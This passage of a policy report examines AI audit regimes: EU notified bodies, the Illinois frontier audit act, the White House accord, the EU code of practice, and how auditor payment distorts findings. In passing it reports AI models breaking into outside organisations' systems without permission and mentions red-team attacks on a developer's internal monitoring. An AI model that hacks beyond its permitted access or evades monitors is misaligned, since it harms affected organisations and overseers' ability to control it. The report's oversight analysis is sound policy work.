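The Act gives providers less room to decide that they are not covered than New York gives employers. A provider can argue that a system on the high-risk list does only a minor task, but it must record its reasons, and it cannot use this exception for a system that profiles people, as software that ranks job applicants usually does.

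If the vendor sold the hospital chatbot in the EU, how demanding the checks are would depend on what the chatbot does. A chatbot that only books appointments would probably not be high-risk. One that advises patients on their medication could well count as a medical device, and software that informs treatment decisions generally needs to be assessed by a notified body.

### How notified bodies work

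A certifier applies to a national authority, which examines the certifier's independence, staff, procedures and insurance. Applicants normally include a certificate from an accreditation body. The national authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate and two months otherwise. The Commission lists approved certifiers in a database called NANDO.

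For a face-recognition system, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can see the data used to train and test the system, ask for more evidence and run its own tests. If it still cannot decide, it can ask for access to the trained model. The certificate lasts up to four years, with regular audits during that time, and a significant change to the system can require a new assessment.

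On paper this is a much deeper check than a New York bias audit, but the number of customers depends partly on the standards. Until the standards exist, every provider of remote face recognition for private use needs a notified body. Once they do, a provider that follows them in full can assess itself, so a certifier that hires face recognition specialists risks losing much of its market.

The standards are late. The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for them in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The first major draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. That month, the organisations also changed their procedures, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

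### What the postponement does to assessors

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, citing the missing standards and slow progress in designating national authorities and assessment bodies.

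Firms that prepared early bear much of the cost of the delay. If a certifier had hired ten AI specialists at €120,000 a year each to be ready for August 2026, the extra 16 months would cost it €1.6 million in salaries before the duties brought in any fees. A large certifier could move these people to medical devices or voluntary ISO 42001 audits, but a start-up might run out of money. A competitor that had hired nobody would have lost nothing, so firms have less reason to believe the next deadline will hold.

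Keeping the original date would have forced assessors to judge systems without agreed technical criteria, and two notified bodies could have reached opposite conclusions about the same product. They can use the delay to train staff and settle methods, but only if someone pays for the preparation.

### What happened with medical devices

Europe has relied on notified bodies to check medical devices since the 1990s, and the results show that these bodies can both check too little and take too long. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received them before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

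PIP's notified body, the large German certifier TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. A German patient who sued the certifier argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in that case that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act if they saw signs that a device might not meet the requirements. This left a large gap, because a company that hides its fraud well gives its certifier no such signs. An AI assessor that read a provider's documents but never tested the version on sale would have the same weakness.

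The EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017, including compulsory surprise audits. Notified bodies had to apply for designation again under tougher conditions, and the new system soon ran short of capacity. In a January 2023 proposal, the Commission reported that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules by October 2022 and issued 1,990 certificates. More than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

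Patients risked losing working devices because there wasn't time to recertify them. The EU extended manufacturers' deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. These deadlines now fall close to the postponed ones for AI, so a notified body that certifies medical AI may have to assess its clients' software under the AI Act while still recertifying old implants and scanners.

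## Outside audits required of frontier developers

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other American state does. Six companies have each promised the White House to hire one by 31 December 2026, but nobody can enforce these promises. The EU's code of practice calls for outside testing of the models themselves, but developers might be able to use its exceptions quite often.

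| | Illinois act | White House accord | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The six that signed | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" |
| What the outsider examines | Compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks, and internal controls | Whether the company's controls work | What the model can do and how well its safeguards hold |
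| Who qualifies | A competent third party with experience of using frontier safety experts and no financial interest in the developer | Not defined | Independent evaluators with relevant expertise and good information security |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | No stated terms | Adequate access to the model, information, time and resources |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Reports go to a board committee | Report goes to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary if needed |
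| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |
| Start | 1 January 2028 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

### The Illinois act

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to undergo outside audits. These are companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Later training counts toward the total, so a company that used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning would exceed the compute threshold. A start-up with an equally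 powerful model and $400 million in revenue must still publish a transparency report and tell the state about serious incidents, but it does not need an auditor.

Each large developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, which results would lead it to add safeguards, and how it protects its model weights from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The hospital's chatbot could harm hundreds of patients one at a time and still fall well short of this definition.

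California and New York have very similar laws, but neither requires an audit, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out. Illinois enacted its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks. If there were material deviations, the report describes and explains them and recommends how the developer could comply better. It also assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The report discloses who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they saw. These disclosures would be a clear improvement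 on the reports that developers published in 2025, which often left out the methods of outside tests.

The act's independence rules bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bar the developer from making payment depend on the findings. The act doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly break the rule, but it is less clear how the rule applies to METR, which takes no fees from developers but uses their models for free. The act also doesn't expressly ban auditors from reviewing a framework they helped write, whereas New York City's hiring law excludes auditors who helped build the hiring tool being audited.

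The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. A large accounting firm that has worked with such specialists could probably qualify. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which in financial auditing means a detailed rulebook. Frontier safety has no equivalent yet, so two competent auditors could do very different amounts of work and both comply. Illinois does not license auditors, although a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would.

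The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including the full versions of whatever the developer publishes in redacted form. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are reasonable for documents that describe how to get past a safeguard, but they make it harder for an auditor to defend a disputed finding months later. Because the act does not mention tests, an auditor who wants to test a developer's monitoring system on samples of misbehaviour may have to negotiate for permission.

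### What the state of Illinois can see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove only what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

State officials who ask for the report also get it "with redactions" under the act, and DLA Piper concludes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full text. But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by state officials from freedom-of-information requests, so the Illinois General Assembly evidently expected officials to hold some. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, or the attorney general might obtain one in a lawsuit. The full report should survive, because the developer has to keep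 it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

This arrangement makes the redaction rule hard to enforce. A developer that redacts too much breaks the law, but the attorney general can hardly judge whether a redaction was necessary without reading the missing passage. The auditor has read it and could say publicly whether the redaction affected its conclusions. METR does this, but the act doesn't require it.

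Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue. The company may well worry more about a published finding that it broke its own safety rules, because customers, investors and lawyers can read it.

The first audit reports are some way off, because the duty to hire an auditor starts on 1 January 2028 and the act sets no date for finishing an audit. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day, so the first auditors will have little past compliance to examine. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028, which could bring audit firms some work in 2027.

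### Following a framework and having a safe model

An auditor can find that a developer followed its framework without learning whether its model is safe. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to adding safeguards if novices using the model can complete more than 40% of the steps in planning a biological attack. In testing, novices complete 35%, and the company releases the model without the extra safeguards. The auditor confirms that the test took place, that the score is right and that the framework required nothing more. The auditor doesn't have to ask whether 35% is already dangerous, or whether better testers would have reached 60% with the same model.

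Suppose a more cautious rival sets its limit at 10%. Its model scores 15%, and the rival launches it two days before the extra safeguards are ready. The rival's published audit records a material deviation, although its model is probably the safer of the two.

The penalties add to this problem. Illinois can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, so their lawyers have a reason to prefer promises that nobody can break, such as a promise to "consider additional safeguards where appropriate". A weak framework is legal, but it must cover ten subjects, including security and the risks from using models inside the company, and the developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Critics can also compare one company's limits with another's.

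Compliance audits are still useful. When a launch is running late, a company may be tempted to skip a test it promised, and an auditor with access to the records has a good chance of noticing. Checking compliance is also more manageable than judging whether a frontier model is safe, because the criteria are written down. Experts disagree about what evidence would show that a model is safe, and very few people are qualified to judge it.

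But an auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had kept its promise to assess its risks and publish the result might have approved the risk report that METR found inadequate in October.

The Illinois act addresses safety testing only indirectly. A developer's framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and the report accompanying each new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

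### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The text takes up about a page and asks for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

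- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts

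The companies also agreed to make sure that their models do not hack into systems. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during testing.

The accord's question for outside auditors is in one way better than Illinois's, because it covers whether a safeguard works. If a developer promises to monitor every coding agent, an auditor working under the accord should check whether the monitor catches anything, whereas an Illinois auditor might be satisfied that it is switched on everywhere.

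Each arrangement might reveal different parts of a recent case. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor following the accord could look for warnings that nobody acted on and report them to the board. An Illinois auditor could do so if the company's framework said how it handles such warnings, and the public would see at least a redacted version of the auditor's report. An outside evaluator who only tested the model might show that it was good at hacking without learning of the warnings.

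In December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates. Stan reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Each company would therefore hire its auditor up to a month before it has the standards the auditor must apply. The auditor could use that month to plan, but if it helped write the standards, it would later be judging its own work.

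Anthropic and OpenAI could try to meet the December deadline with the outside assessors they have already agreed to host. But METR's work at Anthropic is unpaid and covers only particular risks. A company that counted such an arrangement as "hiring an auditor" would be using the phrase loosely, though the accord's wording, "auditor or evaluator", could be read to allow it.

### Whether to start with pledges

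The accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, leaving customers and regulators unsure how far to trust either. An assessor could agree to a narrow scope that excludes the main risks and issue a favourable report that readers mistake for a broad endorsement.

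Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do this work. That is a reason to be careful with her remedies, which include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her commercial interest doesn't weaken her criticism, since anyone can see that a page of general commitments lacks these definitions. Desai also rightly says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, and this applies to Schellman too.

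Others object to relying on promises at all. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The article quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

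The best argument for pledges is speed. The accord was meant to bring auditors into six companies about three months after the signing, whereas Illinois allowed almost 18 months between signature and the first audit duty. Congress has been deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson says that technical progress has made a House task force's earlier recommendations obsolete. Legislators who write detailed rules now might also require methods that are out of date by the time the law takes effect. A year of voluntary audits could show what access auditors need and how long the work takes, and a law could then build on that. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as "a start", and its text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

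This argument only works if the companies report what they learn. If only six board committees see the audits, legislators will know little more in 2028 than they do now. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but a company can learn from its competitors without telling anyone else.

The accord also can't replace the Illinois audit. Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the federal measure requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't require audits. If a federal agency turned it into binding rules and added the missing definitions, those rules might qualify.

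Illinois may, however, give the pledges some legal force. From January 2027 the state can penalise a large developer for a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards would risk a penalty, even though it had no duty to hire the auditor.

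### The EU code of practice

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls for outside testing of the models themselves. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Act doesn't specify who must do the evaluation. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance, and its safety and security chapter adds the call for outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance to the Commission in another way.

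The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Independent external evaluators should test the model for each risk before release, in addition to the company's own tests. Evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets.

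A developer does not need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed. This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a known model, where a second full evaluation would reveal very little. But the developer makes the comparison itself, largely with quick benchmarks and its own knowledge of how the models differ. Quick tests are least reliable when a model has gained an ability that nobody thought to test for.

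The developer can also go ahead if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. It must start the search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Some exception like this is probably unavoidable while only a few hundred people do this work, because a shortage of testers could otherwise block a release that everyone thought was safe.

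The exception could also undermine evaluators who insist on decent conditions, as the AEF-1 standard asks them to. A developer could offer one week with a model, without access to its reasoning, and demand a veto over publication. If every good evaluator declined, the developer could say that it had searched and found nobody. The code requires adequate access and time, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could reply that the search was not serious, but it would need to know what the developer had offered.

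The AI Office should be able to tell whether a developer used external evaluators. Signatories send it a report on each model, with few redactions allowed, and include any available reports by external evaluators. A developer that used none has to explain which exception applied. European officials can therefore see much more than officials in Illinois. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish a summary only where that helps to reduce the risk.

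The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and impose fines. For a company with $20 billion of turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

Outside access at the leading companies has improved a great deal since August, but European rules are not the obvious cause. METR's place inside Anthropic and the assessments at OpenAI both followed public pledges by the companies, and both go further than the code requires. Practice elsewhere is harder to judge, because developers send their reasons for using an exception to the AI Office and need not publish them. Testing time looks like one weak area. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Apollo Research had three days with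 a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. Other outsiders may have had longer, so this alone doesn't show that OpenAI fell short.

### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House accord but stressed that it was only "a start", as Basu reports. In November, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the law also require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

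The waiting period could matter as much to testers as the right to enter, because current testing windows are often very short. A wait before internal use would also give evaluators time to find problems before the model has much chance to cause harm inside the company. The code of practice and most voluntary testing concentrate on the period before public release, when a developer's own staff may already have been using the model for weeks.

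Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic already has METR in its offices, so a law requiring embedded evaluators would cost it little and force its competitors to bring in evaluators too. Compliance also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If audits and evaluators cost $5 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it on them, and a start-up with $100 million would spend 5%.

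The charge is plausible as a warning about how the rules might turn out, since much would depend on who wrote the standards and chose the evaluators. But a revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would exempt start-ups, and a company that wanted only to protect its position would be taking a considerable risk by asking that the government be able to block its training runs.

Sacks had welcomed the accord in September, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. But under the accord, six of the largest companies choose their own auditors and meet to write the standards. This gives them at least as much influence as they would have over a law debated publicly in Congress.

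## Who pays the auditor and what that does to the findings

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and the best experiment on this suggests that it can badly distort the findings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked, these false reports fell by about 80%. The six companies that signed the White House accord are choosing and paying their own auditors.

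### How the arrangement bends a report

The simplest danger of the auditee-pays model is that the assessor fears losing the client. A laboratory that tests a chatbot for its vendor every quarter has a reason to write "minor weakness" instead of "unsafe", because the vendor can take next year's work elsewhere. It can soften its findings without lying, by running fewer tests in areas where it expects problems or by accepting an explanation it would otherwise have questioned.

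Companies can also shop for a favourable audit, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose honest auditors mistakenly pass a dangerous system 20% of the time. A vendor that hires three of them separately and publishes only the best report has a 49% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.8³). Bad results are easy to bury, as some New York employers have shown by paying for bias audits and never posting them.

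An auditor that also sells advice to its client has more to lose by writing a harsh report. If the audit brings in $200,000 a year and the advice brings in $1 million, a harsh report puts $1.2 million at risk.

An evaluator of frontier AI can face this pressure even if it charges no fee, because it needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. METR was unpaid for its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude but still depended on the developers, because it worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. METR described the tests as informal pilots in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* and said nobody should consider either model "audited".

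### When it pays to soften a report

An auditor who cares only about money will soften a report if:

Chance of losing the client × value of future work > chance of exposure × resulting loss

Suppose an honest report raises the auditor's chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, and the future work is worth $5 million. The expected cost of honesty is $2 million. If the auditor softens the report, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out, which would cost it $20 million in lost business and lawsuits. The expected cost of softening is $1 million, so softening is cheaper for the auditor.

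| Situation | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of softening | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor, 5% chance of exposure | $2 million | $1 million | Soften |
| Client chooses the auditor, 15% chance of exposure | $2 million | $3 million | Be honest |
| Random assignment, 5% chance of exposure | $0 | $1 million | Be honest |

An auditor can expect to lose more than it gains by softening a report once the chance of exposure exceeds 10%. Rechecks could plausibly achieve this. If a supervisor rechecks 20% of reports and catches 60% of the softened ones it looks at, the chance of exposure from rechecks alone is 12%.

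Random assignment stops the client from rewarding or punishing the auditor with future work, so the table lists the cost of honesty as zero. That is slightly too low, since a client could still offer a bribe or complain to whoever assigns the auditors. The formula also leaves out conscience. Many auditors would refuse to soften a report for any amount of money, but a client that can choose its auditor may eventually find one who would agree to do it.

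An evaluator that charges nothing can still lose its access to a developer's models and whatever depends on that access. Suppose donors give an evaluator $15 million because it can study unreleased models, and a harsh report carries a 10% chance of losing that access. Reporting honestly would then cost it $1.5 million on average, still more than the $1 million cost of softening the report. Paying this evaluator from a central fund would help only if the fund kept paying after the developer ended its access. A legal right of access would address the problem directly.

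### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimneys, and reports to the state regulator.

The system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a payment reported paying about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

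Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 240 kept the existing system. For the other 233, they changed four things:

- **Assignment:** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- **Central payment:** A fund raised for the study paid a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the tests and a small profit.
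- **Back-checks:** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the audit.
- **Accuracy bonus:** In the second year, auditors earned between $700 and $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported 93% of plants within the limit for airborne dust, but the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

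| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks put in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the incentives changed the reports, and that the reform did not simply attract more honest firms.

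Average pollution was also lower in the reformed group, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

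The size of the fall is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group strongly affect the estimate. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real. They tentatively put the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Some weaker evidence suggests that the bonus mattered, since reported pollution jumped when it began even though actual pollution seems to have been falling. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could easily take the higher pay without doing better audits, and back-checks would be less effective if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients.

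### What could transfer to frontier AI

Paying auditors from a central fund would be the easiest part to copy. The fund would need to set fees high enough for serious work, and those fees would be small for frontier developers.

Random assignment is harder with perhaps ten developers and a handful of qualified auditors. If four firms can do the work and two have a conflict of interest with a particular developer, only two remain in the draw, and the developer can try to stay on good terms with both. Each new auditor also has to learn the company's systems and pass its security checks. For complex work like financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. A fixed three-year term that the developer couldn't end early would keep most of the benefit of random assignment, even if someone chose the auditor by judgement instead of at random.

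Back-checks would work well for some AI tests and badly for others. A frozen copy of a model stays the same, unlike a chimney's output, which changes from day to day, so a second team could rerun a sample of the tests and compare scores. But comparing answers would not settle whether a developer's monitoring is adequate, because two honest experts may disagree. If auditors earned a bonus for accuracy on such judgements, they might learn to predict what the checker will say.

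Gujarat's back-checkers also came from colleges that never audited the plants in the study. In frontier AI, the people best able to recheck METR's work may be its partners or competitors, or may hope to work there. National AI institutes are the most plausible independent checkers, if they have staff to spare. With ten audits a year, a 20% rate means only two back-checks, so rechecking part of every audit would make more sense.

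The drop in pollution may be the result least likely to carry over to AI audits. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because an accurate report could lead the regulator to cut off their electricity. Under the White House accord, an honest auditor can only report a problem to a board committee. Better payment rules could make audit reports more accurate without making the company act on them.

### Enron and the credit ratings

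Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from selling it other services. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped Carl Bass, an in-house expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from working on Enron matters. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December. People remember this case because it went so wrong, so we can't infer much from it about how often auditors give in, but it involved both the fear of losing a client and the sale of other services.

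Credit rating agencies offer broader evidence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities later suffered heavy losses. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this payment arrangement was part of the problem. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency the companies paid and one that investors paid, and found that the ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

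In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that an agency would receive some payment even if the client disliked its rating. California's ban on paying AI verifiers fees that depend on their results, and a similar rule in Illinois, address the same problem. But these measures don't stop a disappointed client from hiring a different firm the next year.

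### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of the auditee-pays model usually argue that an auditor has little to sell except its credibility. If hospitals stopped trusting a laboratory, vendors would have no reason to buy its reports. The argument is stronger in a small market, where each auditor has more to lose and everyone hears about a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept this point, and in a companion study they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat.

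That premium did not prevent widespread false reporting. Reputation helps only if people who value accuracy influence who gets hired. In Gujarat the regulator thought the audits were useless and gave most of them only a cursory review, so auditors had more to gain from a reputation among plants for being easy to deal with than from impressing the regulator.

Concern for reputation can also fail to restrain auditors inside a large firm. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue of about $9 billion, so risking the whole firm to keep them made no financial sense. But the partners who worked on Enron depended heavily on it and would bear only part of the firm's losses. Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002, after a conviction for obstructing justice that the US Supreme Court later overturned. Its clients punished it severely, but too late to help Enron's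 shareholders.

METR supports the defence better, because its income comes from donors who want accurate findings. In August 2026 it reported in its *Updates* that it had received about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. If a scandal would cost it that much, even a 5% chance of exposure would have an expected cost of about $3.6 million, more than the $2 million that honesty costs in the earlier example.

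METR's record with Anthropic is also encouraging. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and METR reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities. In May METR criticised the reasoning in one of Anthropic's risk reports. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR more access in October. But outsiders can't see which findings evaluators elsewhere chose not to press, or which evaluators developers quietly stopped inviting.

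### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues want urgent research on other ways to pay for audits but don't recommend a particular one, because there is little evidence on which works best. The alternatives all reduce the client's influence over the auditor but have their own problems.

**Insurers** have a direct interest in accurate findings because they pay when things go wrong, but only up to the limit of the policy. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm, and the policy covers $50 million. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $50,000. The insurer would not spend $1 million on an audit that removed this risk, although the audit would be well worth the money to everyone else. Insurers are therefore better suited to paying for checks on the hospital's chatbot than on catastrophic risks.

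**An industry levy** would stop any single developer from threatening its auditor's income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund to which frontier companies would contribute. The developers' Frontier Model Forum would bring in the founding members and provide the initial money. If the developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.03% would raise $30 million a year, enough for the basic level of testing estimated earlier. Control is a more serious problem than cost, since developers that all prefer gentle auditors could run the fund to favor them. In a voluntary scheme, an unhappy developer could also stop paying.

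**A regulator's pool** is closest to the Gujarat design and could be compulsory. It would need protection from budget cuts and from politicians who wanted a particular company to pass or fail. The Gujarat experiment supports it less than it might seem to, because researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money. Duflo and colleagues show that auditors respond to better incentives, but not that a government office would maintain those incentives for twenty years.

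Customers want to know the truth about a product before they buy it, but each would rather another customer paid to find out. Suppose an audit of a chatbot costs £200,000 and is worth £30,000 to each of 20 hospitals. Together the hospitals would gain £600,000, but none would buy the audit alone. They could share the cost through a purchasing group. Even then, they would have little reason to pay for tests of dangers to people who aren't their patients, and little power to make a frontier developer open its files.

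Philanthropy already pays for much of the work on frontier models. Tech Policy Press calls this funding unpredictable and insufficient. Judging by its fundraising, METR, the best-known evaluator, seems to have enough money, though smaller groups may still struggle. Dependence on one donor is a more persistent problem. Epoch AI's *Funders* reports that the organisation, a non-profit that measures AI progress, received $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, on top of more than $3 million earlier in the year. A donor that large could influence an organisation's priorities without asking for anything. Donors who worry about AI may also find alarming results more interesting than reassuring ones, which would bias evaluators in the opposite direction from fees.

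For frontier developers, a compulsory levy with an independent body choosing the auditors looks like the best of these options. It would raise enough money, remove each developer's leverage over its auditor, and prevent developers from leaving the scheme when they disliked a report. The audits would still need rechecking, and the body that chose the auditors would need supervision.

### How AI evaluators handle money, shares and staff

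METR has become stricter about donations. Barnes, its founder, wrote in an earlier fundraising post that it would accept money from employees of AI companies other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from anyone employed by a frontier developer. The change makes sense because even junior employees often own shares that could lose value after an unfavorable report.

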